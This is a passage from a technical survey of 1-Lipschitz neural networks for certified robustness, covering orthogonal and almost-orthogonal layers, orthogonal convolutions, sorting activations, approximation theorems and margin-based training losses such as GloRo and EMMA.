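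The BRO layer of Lai and colleagues needs no iteration. It reverses every direction in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 1), the resulting matrix has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Computing the matrix only requires inverting a square matrix as wide as θ, which can be much smaller than the layer. A square invertible θ would always give −I, so θ has to be narrower than it is tall. One BRO layer can only reflect, and a rotation takes at least two. Lai and colleagues accept this limit because deep networks of BRO layers performed about as well as those built from LOT or SOC.

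*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduces AOL, which rescales each column of θ instead of making the columns perpendicular. The proof that the result is 1-Lipschitz uses only the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For the first layer of the two-class network from the first section, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the scaling factors are 1/√3 and 1/√2. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, whereas dividing by the spectral norm would give 1 and 0.38.

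That gain is small. AOL's more important effect is that training favours nearly perpendicular columns of θ without an explicit orthogonality constraint. If the columns are perpendicular, the rescaled matrix preserves every length. The more they overlap, the more the output shrinks, which makes large margins harder to reach.

### Layers with a built-in activation

CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers contain their own activation function, so the constraint applies to the linear and nonlinear parts together. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

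x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

At any input, the layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀSW, where S is diagonal with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|. The added x acts as a residual connection, but the Lipschitz bound stays at 1 instead of doubling as it does in an ordinary residual block.

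CPL needs an estimate of the spectral norm ‖W‖. SLL (the SDP-based Lipschitz layer) replaces it with the closed-form factors of AOL:

x − 2WᵀQ⁻²D² ReLU(Wx + b).

Q is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers, and D contains the AOL factors for WᵀQ⁻¹. Each hidden unit thus has its own scale, whereas CPL uses the same scale for all of them.

A Sandwich layer puts the activation between two matrices:

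√2 · AᵀΨ σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where σ is the activation, Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and A and B are two blocks of one semi-orthogonal matrix with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. This form satisfies the conditions of LipSDP, the semidefinite program from the previous section, without solving it. The individual matrices need not be 1-Lipschitz. With A = B = I/√2, no bias and Ψ = diag(10, 0.1), the first matrix multiplies one input by 10, the second multiplies the other by 10, and the norm product is 100. For ReLU, the scaling cancels and the layer computes ReLU(x), with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

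Networks can also include residual connections as separate blocks. Trockman and Kolter use a block that outputs αg(x) + (1 − α)x, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1. This block is 1-Lipschitz if g is. Another block applies g to half of the channels and passes the other half on unchanged. It preserves the length of every input if g does, whereas the two terms in Trockman and Kolter's average can cancel. For example, if g(x) = −x and α = 1/2, the average is always 0.

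### Why convolutions are harder

A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel at every position of an image. It is a linear map, but its full matrix has a row for every output value and is too large to orthogonalise directly. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the whole layer orthogonal, because neighbouring positions share inputs.

The kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has Euclidean norm 1, but convolving a one-dimensional signal with it turns a constant signal of 1s into a signal of √2s, so the Lipschitz constant is √2. If the kernel moves two steps at a time (a stride of 2), its windows don't overlap and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

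*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign, so an orthogonal convolution has to mix channels to do anything more. The theorem assumes circular padding, where a kernel reaching past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

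#### Building the kernel from shifts

BCOP, the method of Li and colleagues, builds such kernels from symmetric projectors, which are matrices P with P = P² = Pᵀ. A projector splits the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, Px and (I − P)x. The kernel [P, I − P] keeps one part in place and moves the other by one pixel, so it preserves length. For example, if there are two channels and P selects the first, the kernel shifts only the second.

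To build a k×k kernel, BCOP alternates k − 1 horizontal and k − 1 vertical kernels of this kind and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix before or after them. It obtains the 2k − 1 matrices it needs from the Björck iteration. Every one-dimensional orthogonal convolution has this form, but Li and colleagues found two-dimensional ones that do not.

The rank of a projector, the number of independent directions it keeps, is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot change it gradually. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form disconnected pieces, and training stays in the piece where it starts. For 2×2 kernels with n channels there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels. Li and colleagues fix every rank at half the number of channels, which restricts training to one piece. They prove that if the number of channels is doubled, this piece can reproduce any BCOP convolution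 of the original size, though it then needs four times as many parameters.

SOC stays closer to an ordinary convolution. It takes an unconstrained kernel M and subtracts a copy that is flipped horizontally and vertically, with its input and output channels exchanged. Convolving with the resulting kernel is equivalent to multiplying by a skew-symmetric matrix, whose exponential is orthogonal. SOC applies this exponential by convolving the image repeatedly and summing the results, weighted by the coefficients of the exponential series. Singla and Feizi found that a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network took 54.6% less time to train with SOC than with BCOP, and its certified accuracy was 3.91 percentage points higher. With 30 or more layers, the gain in certified accuracy was at least ten points.

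#### Working with frequencies

Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Under circular padding, a convolution with c channels multiplies the c values at each frequency by that frequency's own c×c matrix of complex numbers. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when every one of these matrices preserves length, so a program can apply the formulas in the table to one frequency at a time.

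A convolution is orthogonal only if it multiplies every frequency by a factor of magnitude 1. The kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) does not meet this condition, because it multiplies a constant signal, the lowest frequency, by √2 and turns a signal that alternates between 1 and −1, the highest frequency, into 0.

An image of s×s pixels has s² frequencies, so a Cayley layer inverts 1,024 matrices for a 32×32 image and 50,176 for a 224×224 one. The resulting kernel generally covers the whole image, even if the free kernel was 3×3. Storing it for an ordinary convolution would be impractical, so the layer also transforms its input to frequencies and back at prediction time. Trained layers preserve the length of their inputs very accurately when they do not reduce the number of channels. Trockman and Kolter measured ratios of output length to input length between 0.99999 and 1.00001 for random inputs to such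 layers.

Circular padding mixes features from opposite edges of the image. Trockman and Kolter expect little harm from this when the subject is in the centre. LOT and BRO pad the image with zeros before the transform and remove the border afterwards, which separates the edges but loses a little of the signal.

#### Stride

Convolutional networks usually shrink the image in deeper layers by using a stride of 2. The Cayley map doesn't work with this stride because it has to invert a convolution, and a layer that skips positions has no inverse. Trockman and Kolter emulate the stride by stacking the four pixels of each 2×2 block as channels, which quadruples the number of channels, and then using a convolution with stride 1.

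According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), emulating a stride of s can increase the computation needed for orthogonalisation by a factor of s⁶, because it multiplies the number of input channels by s² and orthogonalisation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. For a stride of 2, that factor is 64.

Its own method, AOC, avoids the rearrangement by merging two kernels into one. The first is a BCOP kernel with stride 1. The second is as wide as its stride, so the patches it is applied to do not overlap, and it can be made orthogonal by reshaping an orthogonal matrix into a kernel. Merging a 2×2 BCOP kernel with a 2×2 kernel of stride 2 gives a single orthogonal 3×3 kernel of stride 2. The number of channels between the two kernels must be chosen so that the first does not widen the signal before the second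 narrows it, because that would lose orthogonality, as in the example of (x, 0).

### Optimising directly on the orthogonal matrices

All these maps run again at every training step. The alternative is to start from an orthogonal W and make only updates that keep it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step doesn't do this. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The part of G that respects the constraint, to first order, corresponds to the skew-symmetric matrix

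A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

Simply subtracting a multiple of WA still fails, because a straight step leaves a curved surface. In two dimensions, a step of size 0.01 lengthens every vector by only 0.005%, but 100,000 such steps lengthen it by a factor of about 148. The update therefore follows the surface:

W_new = W · exp(−ηA),

where η is the learning rate. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so W_new is too.

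Hu and colleagues need less computation for this because large networks train with small steps. If the entries of the update are small, three terms of the exponential series are enough, and their program adds a fourth and a fifth term for larger updates. It computes the exact exponential only if the update's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, reaches 1. At 0.05, the threshold for adding the fourth term, Singla and Feizi's formula limits the error to about 0.00002. SOC cannot leave out terms in this way because it takes the exponential of the whole parameter matrix, not just of the latest update.

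Small errors still add up over many steps, so after each pass through the data the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which requires a full singular value decomposition. Averaging recent weights helps stabilise training, but the average of two orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal. The average of I and −I, for example, is the zero matrix. Hu and colleagues instead add up the skew-symmetric updates from the last few steps, return to the weights from before those steps, and apply half of the total.

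This works only for matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for a convolution kernel that keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and they list it as an open question.

#### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, the network Hu and colleagues built around this optimiser, gets by without learned convolution kernels. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

X is the image's feature map, p a learned number for each position, b a bias, and σ a 1-Lipschitz activation. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. S shifts four groups of channels by one pixel, one group each to the left, right, up and down, and leaves the remaining channels in place. It has no parameters, and it preserves every length because it only rearranges values.

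R determines which combinations of channels S moves. Without S, RᵀR would be the identity and R would have no effect. RᵀSR is an orthogonal convolution whose kernel consists of five projectors arranged in a cross, so the idea is close to BCOP's. But in practice the program never constructs this kernel and has no projector to orthogonalise. A single block reaches only adjacent pixels, but a stack of blocks reaches further, as a stack of 3×3 convolutions does.

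The shifts are circular, as the theorem on single-channel convolutions requires. Hu and colleagues first found that padding the edges with zeros worked better, and suspected that the network used the zeros to locate the edges. The term p provides this information directly, and with p included, circular shifts worked better. Adding p does not affect the Lipschitz constant, because it moves every input by the same amount. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

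LipNeXt needs only matrix products and shifts, so it can train in 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues had occasional overflows when they tried this with LiResNet, and BRO layers need complex numbers, which standard software handles less efficiently. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million.

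### A comparison from 2024

Papers on new layers usually report results from large networks and long training, which makes the layers hard to compare. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach, Brau and colleagues trained seven types of layer under equal conditions: the same architecture in four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, the same loss, and 24 hours on one A100 processor. For each combination, they used a validation set to choose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random settings. The comparison does not include BRO, AOC and LipNeXt, which came later.

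In the table, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width, s the image width and t the number of iterations. The last three columns give certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 for the best-performing size. Imagenette is a small ten-class selection of larger ImageNet photographs.

| Layer | Cost of constraining the weights | Work on each input | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
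|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | c²k²t | one convolution per series term | 66.3% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | s²c²k² | two convolutions | 65.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | s²c³t | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 21.9% | not reported |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | two convolutions | 62.8% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | c³k⁴ | one convolution | 61.5% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | c³k³ + c³kt | one convolution | 61.5% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
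| Cayley | s²c³ | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

The best layer varied by dataset. SOC came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (34.9% on the latter), LOT on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL on Imagenette. CPL took only slightly longer to train than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. The second-largest networks usually did best because the largest ones completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

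AOL and BCOP run as fast as an ordinary convolution at prediction time because their kernels can be stored. Prach and colleagues recommended these two where prediction speed is crucial, SOC where computing power is plentiful, and CPL in most other cases.

The results complicate the argument for strict orthogonality. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL and SLL, although these layers should have trained worse than the orthogonal ones if shrinking directions were the main difficulty. CPL beat three of the four orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10, while Cayley, which is orthogonal to five decimal places, came last. Training may remove the shrinkage by itself. According to Hu and colleagues, AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even if they don't start that way.

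Prach and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters more. SOC, CPL and SLL, which contain a residual connection, generally did best. AOL and LOT, which start as the identity, came next. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature. Trockman and Kolter suspected in 2021 that precise control over the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality. When they lowered the constant of their Cayley network to 0.85, its certified accuracy rose from 59.16% to 59.99% and its clean accuracy fell to 74.35%, about the level of a simpler layer that is 1-Lipschitz but not orthogonal.

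### Faster implementations

Some of the computational overhead in the 2024 comparison came from the implementations rather than the mathematics. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2025) presents a software library that reimplements most of these layers with a common interface. Its default convolution, AOC, needs no Fourier transform, and training with it on ImageNet takes at most 13% longer than with unconstrained convolutions.

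The library also changes SOC. The original layer evaluates the exponential series for every image, so prediction takes longer as the number of terms grows. Boissin and colleagues instead compute the exponential of the kernel itself, once per weight update, and then apply a single convolution. With five terms, a 3×3 kernel grows to 9×9, and since standard software is optimised for small kernels, the gain in speed is limited. The main benefit is lower memory use, because training stores one intermediate image instead of one per term. This allows larger networks and batches. They also propose replacing the Cayley map in Sandwich layers with an AOC kernel, which would again avoid the Fourier transform.

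Certificates computed with L = 1 rely on every layer being 1-Lipschitz, so the library tests each layer numerically. For linear layers, it builds the full matrix of a convolution on small 8×8 images and checks that the singular values are within a small tolerance of 1. For activations, it computes the slope at sampled inputs. One of these tests exposed an error in the published code of the HouseHolder activation function. A factor of 1/√2 was missing, so the function's Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the product of the Lipschitz constants would be 32, and certificates computed with L = 1 could be up to 32 times too large.

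## Activation functions and what 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers can still give certificates that are much too small. Suppose a binary classifier predicts the class from the sign of a score F. If F is 1-Lipschitz, |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it is a sound certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that wherever the gradient of F is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance. If the gradient has length 1 everywhere around the boundary, the certificate there is exact. Square orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's length, but the activation functions between them may shorten it.

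### How ReLU loses length

ReLU can shorten a vector. For example, it turns (1, −3), which has length 3.16, into (1, 0), which has length 1. Gradients lose length in the same way during backpropagation.

Requiring every layer of a ReLU network to be 1-Lipschitz can shrink the network's output. For example, |x| is usually written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network whose two layers each have spectral norm √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2.

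Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that no other ReLU network of this kind can represent |x|. Their theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on each neuron separately. If such a network has one output, and its gradient has length 1 at almost every input, it computes a linear function. The proof works backwards from the output:

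1. The gradient starts as the last layer's weight vector w, and each earlier layer multiplies it by activation slopes and a weight matrix. No step can lengthen it, so it can end with length 1 only if w has length 1 and no step shortens it.
2. If s_i is the slope of the activation at unit i, the first step changes w_i to s_i·w_i. The squared length falls by the sum of (1 − s_i²)·w_i² over all units, which must therefore be 0.
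3. None of these terms is negative, so each unit has either w_i = 0 or a slope of 1 or −1. An activation that never decreases cannot have slope −1.
4. Every unit that affects the output therefore has slope 1 and acts as a linear function. The last two layers merge into one linear layer, and the argument repeats until only one layer is left.

These networks cannot represent |x|, because it is not linear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. They lack a property that Anil and colleagues call gradient norm preservation. Anil and colleagues also prove that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, setting all the singular values of its weight matrices to 1 leaves its function unchanged. Restricting such a network to orthogonal weights therefore does not reduce its expressive power.

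ReLU also affects classifiers, even though they do not need a gradient of length 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with weights that guaranteed a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The largest slope they observed on the training data was about 8, while a network with a sorting activation came much closer to 10. Tighter Lipschitz limits also made ReLU units stay active more often. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active for every image and so added no nonlinearity.

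### Sorting activations

The third step of the proof suggests replacing ReLU with either an activation that also has slope −1, such as the absolute value, or one that acts on several neurons together. Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation of the second kind, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller.

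MaxMin turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which has the same entries and so the same length, √10. It leaves (4, 2) unchanged. The two inputs are 3.16 apart but the outputs are only 1.41 apart, so MaxMin has reduced the distance between them.

MaxMin never increases the distance between two inputs. If their entries are in the same order, MaxMin either leaves both inputs alone or swaps the entries of both, which preserves their distance. If their orders differ, the straight line between the inputs passes through a point whose two entries are equal, where swapping changes nothing. MaxMin preserves the length of the line on each side of that point, so the outputs cannot be further apart than the inputs.

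MaxMin can represent |x| with weights of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which MaxMin sorts into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|.

In the Euclidean norm, MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive. To build MaxMin from the absolute value, apply the matrix H from the section on interval bounds, which turns (x, y) into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and applying H again gives the maximum and the minimum. (This does not work in the l-infinity norm, where H has norm √2.)

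Larger groups add no expressive power in principle, because stacked MaxMin layers can sort any list by swapping neighbours. However, this takes many layers. Anil and colleagues measured the effect by training networks to approximate a high-dimensional cone with slope 1. They scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on two sets of points, where a perfect cone scores 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
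|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting whole layers is often harder to train, however, so practical networks mostly use MaxMin.

### Approximation theorems

Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, to any accuracy, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses two facts about these networks. First, a single linear layer can take any two values at any two points, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. Second, the maximum or minimum of two MaxMin networks can be computed by a third, which runs the two side by side, sorts their outputs and keeps one.

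To approximate a target g, we fix a point x and choose networks that each agree with g at x and at one other point. The minimum of enough of these networks equals g at x and is at most δ above g everywhere. Repeating this for enough points x and taking the maximum of these minimums gives a network within δ of g everywhere.

For Euclidean distances between inputs, the theorem requires the longest row of the first matrix to have length 1 and the largest row sum of absolute values in every later matrix to be 1. The networks in the previous section limit spectral norms instead. The proof fails for them because it runs two networks side by side, which stacks their first matrices and can push the spectral norm above 1. Two copies of the row (1, 0) have spectral norm √2 when stacked. In experiments, Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that MaxMin networks with spectral-norm limits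 failed to approximate, but they had no proof that none exists. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) still listed the question as open in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*.

The theorem can still be used for certification despite its restriction to one output, because a separate network can approximate each logit. If each network is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two logits changes at most twice as fast as the input, so the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2. In the l-infinity norm, the theorem extends directly to several outputs.

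Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that ReLU is sufficient if the network has residual connections. Their layers are the CPL layers of the previous section with an adjustable step size τ:

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has spectral norm at most 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. The linearity theorem does not apply, because the layer adds its input back. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer is exactly MaxMin: for the input (1, 3), it subtracts (−2, 2) and returns (3, 1).

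Any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions whose gradients have norm at most 1. Such functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, and residual layers can compute the maximums and minimums one pair at a time. The first theorem of Murari and colleagues allows unlimited width and depth and sets no separate limit on the norm of the linear map at the input. Implemented networks do limit this norm, so the theorem does not cover them.

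The second theorem fixes the width at d + 3 for d inputs. The network keeps a copy of the input in d neurons, compares values in two others, and stores a running maximum in the last. It needs extra linear maps between the residual layers, but explicit constraints on every weight make the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only a weaker result. Networks of the first kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz, so they cannot be certified with L = 1. Murari and colleagues leave approximation under the 1-Lipschitz constraint to future work.

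None of these theorems limits how deep the network may need to be. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with ordinary networks, which need only two layers to approximate any continuous function.

### Does a Lipschitz limit prevent accurate classification?

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, mentions the criticism that limiting the Lipschitz constant may restrict a network's capabilities too much. For classes that are some distance apart, the limit by itself does not prevent accurate classification. Suppose every point of class A is at least 2r away from every point of class B. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest point of each class, and define

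f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / (2r).

Moving x by some distance changes d_A and d_B by at most that distance, so f has Lipschitz constant at most 2/(2r) = 1/r. At a point of class A, d_A is 0 and d_B is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At a point of class B, f is at most −1. The sign of f therefore classifies every point correctly and cannot change within a distance r of any of them. If two points of different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r for both.

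Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove this with a slightly different function and measure distances between classes in real data. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the Euclidean norm, and 0.392 in the l-infinity norm. Certified radii of half these distances, 2.29 and 0.196, are therefore possible for these images. Researchers usually test smaller radii of 36/255 (0.141) and 8/255 (0.031).

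This classifier memorises its examples, and Huster and colleagues expect it to do poorly on new images. But it shows that the Lipschitz limit allows a perfect and robust fit to the training data. If a 1-Lipschitz network does worse than this, the shortfall comes from its architecture, the optimisation, or the difficulty of generalising from a finite number of examples.

Huster and colleagues penalised the norm product of a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST. Strengthening the penalty at first enlarged the certified radii, then only reduced clean accuracy. Adding layers helped little. They attribute this limit to the architecture. The same pattern appeared on the training images, whereas a network that generalised badly would have done much better on those than on the test images.

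They also prove a limit for ReLU networks in the l-infinity norm. Along a straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, add up to at most 2k, where k is the norm product. A linear function with slope 1 has a total of 2, which k = 1 allows. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. Each further oscillation raises the total and therefore the norm product the network needs.

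Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm. This assumption is false, because the column (1, 1) has spectral norm √2 and l-infinity norm 1. The linearity theorem of Anil and colleagues gives a sound argument for the Euclidean case. Both results concern ReLU networks with constrained layers. Huster and colleagues called for networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

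### Networks for the l-infinity norm

In the l-infinity norm, a standard network can fall short of the largest possible certified radius, even with an activation that preserves the gradient. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show this for networks in which the absolute weights of each neuron sum to at most 1 and the activation is any 1-Lipschitz function of one number. One of their examples is logical OR on d inputs of 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible, but these networks cannot guarantee more than 1/(2d).

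To see why, suppose all d inputs start at 0, where OR is 0. Switching any one of them to 1 makes OR equal to 1. Switching input i changes a first-layer neuron by at most |w_i|, so the neuron's changes over all d possible switches add up to at most 1. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these neurons, and its absolute weights also sum to at most 1, so its changes add up to at most 1 too. The same holds for every later layer, including both logits. At least one of the d switches therefore changes the two logits by at most 2/d in total. If the network classifies the inputs before and after that switch correctly, at least one of them has a margin of 1/d or less. In the l-infinity norm the certified radius is half the margin, so that input's radius is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

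MaxMin avoids this limit by computing maximums directly, but it compares only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of d numbers requires more than log₂ d layers, so approximating the maximum of 784 numbers requires at least 11. Representing every Boolean function of d inputs requires depth proportional to d. Earlier MaxMin networks for this norm had at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train.

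Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the weighted sum altogether. Each of their neurons computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus a bias. The triangle inequality makes this 1-Lipschitz for any w. With large negative weights, the neuron computes a maximum: for x = (0.2, 0.9), w = (−5, −5) and b = −5, the output is 5.9 − 5 = 0.9. Two layers of these neurons can represent any Boolean function, and networks of width d + 2 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function in this norm with one output.

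Training is difficult because only the input with the largest difference receives a gradient. In an early attempt, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed during a pass through the data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore start with the l_p norm for p = 8, which spreads the gradient over all inputs. They then raise p to 1,000 and finish with the l-infinity norm. The network is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz only in this last stage.

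SortNet, from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, uses all the sorted values instead of only the largest. Each neuron adds its biases to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum in which the k-th largest has weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). Training avoids the sorting by dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is that maximum exactly when it remains and the k − 1 larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), so the maximum equals the weighted sum on average. With ρ = 0, SortNet becomes an l-infinity-distance net.

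The table gives the certified accuracies from the 2022 SortNet paper. The versions with a head add a small ordinary network on top, certified with IBP.

| Network | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 2.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| l-infinity-distance net, 2021 | 92.64% | 50.94% | 33.30% | not reported |
| the same with a head | 93.09% | 51.05% | 35.42% | 16.31% |
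| l-infinity-distance net, improved training | 93.20% | 54.12% | 40.06% | 11.04% |
| SortNet | 93.40% | 56.67% | 40.39% | not reported |
| SortNet with a head | not reported | 56.94% | 39.99% | 18.18% |

At 8/255, most of the improvement since 2021 comes from better training of the l-infinity-distance net. These results are four years old, but SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is still about 4.5 points above the best IBP-based result from 2026 in the earlier section. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher (54.84% against 53.69%). At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the newer IBP-based methods are well ahead.

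## Training 1-Lipschitz networks for large margins, and the accuracy reached

A known Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins are large. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions, but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is its margin divided by √2, so the usual Euclidean test radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which certifies a radius of 0.24.

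### Cross-entropy when the logits cannot grow

Béthune and colleagues prove that an ordinary network's cross-entropy on a training set can approach zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its logits, so cross-entropy still produces a large gradient on images whose margin is already well above what a certificate needs. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones all have the same logit. A margin of 0.2 is enough for a certificate at 36/255 but gives the correct class a probability of only 12%. A margin of 2, ten times as large, gives it 45%. The gradient with respect to the correct logit has size 1 minus this probability, so it falls only from 0.88 to 0.55.

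With two classes and a small margin M, the loss ln(1 + e^(−M)) is close to ln 2 − M/2. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the average margin and little on how margins vary across images. Training can lower it by enlarging the margins of easy images, while harder images keep margins too small to certify.

### Losses with a required margin

The hinge loss includes the required margin directly:

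loss = max(0, √2·ε − M).

Its gradient is zero for images certified at radius ε and has the same size for all others. Only the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class receive a gradient.

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset m from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy. Tsuzuku and colleagues used such a loss in 2018, and Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t:

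loss = −t · log p_y, where p = softmax((f − m·e_y)/t).

Here f is the vector of logits, and e_y is 1 for the correct class y and 0 elsewhere. The offset m is typically √2·ε, so the correct class must still have the largest logit after the required margin is subtracted from it. As t approaches zero, this loss becomes the hinge loss, max(0, m − M).

Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo in 2021, which adds an artificial "abstain" class to the network. If j is the predicted class, the new class has the logit

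f_abstain = max (f_i + ε·K_ji), with the maximum over all classes i other than j.

K_ji bounds how fast the difference between logits j and i can change. It equals the Lipschitz bound of all layers before the last, multiplied by the distance between the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes. If the network does not abstain, its prediction is certified at radius ε. Training applies cross-entropy to all the logits, including the new one. The layers need not be 1-Lipschitz, because the loss penalises a large K.

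The abstain logit depends only on the closest rival, which can change from one pass through the data to the next. Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens while developing LiResNet, the network with linear residual blocks. During the first 100 passes, the closest rival changed between passes for more than 30% of images on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Training against a new rival can therefore undo progress against the previous one.

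Their EMMA loss (efficient margin maximisation) gives every wrong class its own offset:

loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i·K_yi) ).

ε_i is the radius the network already certifies against class i, (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε. Training treats ε_i as a constant when computing the gradient. If class i scores higher than the correct class, ε_i is 0 and training corrects the classification error first. If the correct class leads by less than the required margin of ε·K_yi, the offset raises the score of class i to equal that of the correct class. Once the lead reaches that margin, class i gets the full offset of ε·K_yi.

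### The same logits under GloRo and EMMA

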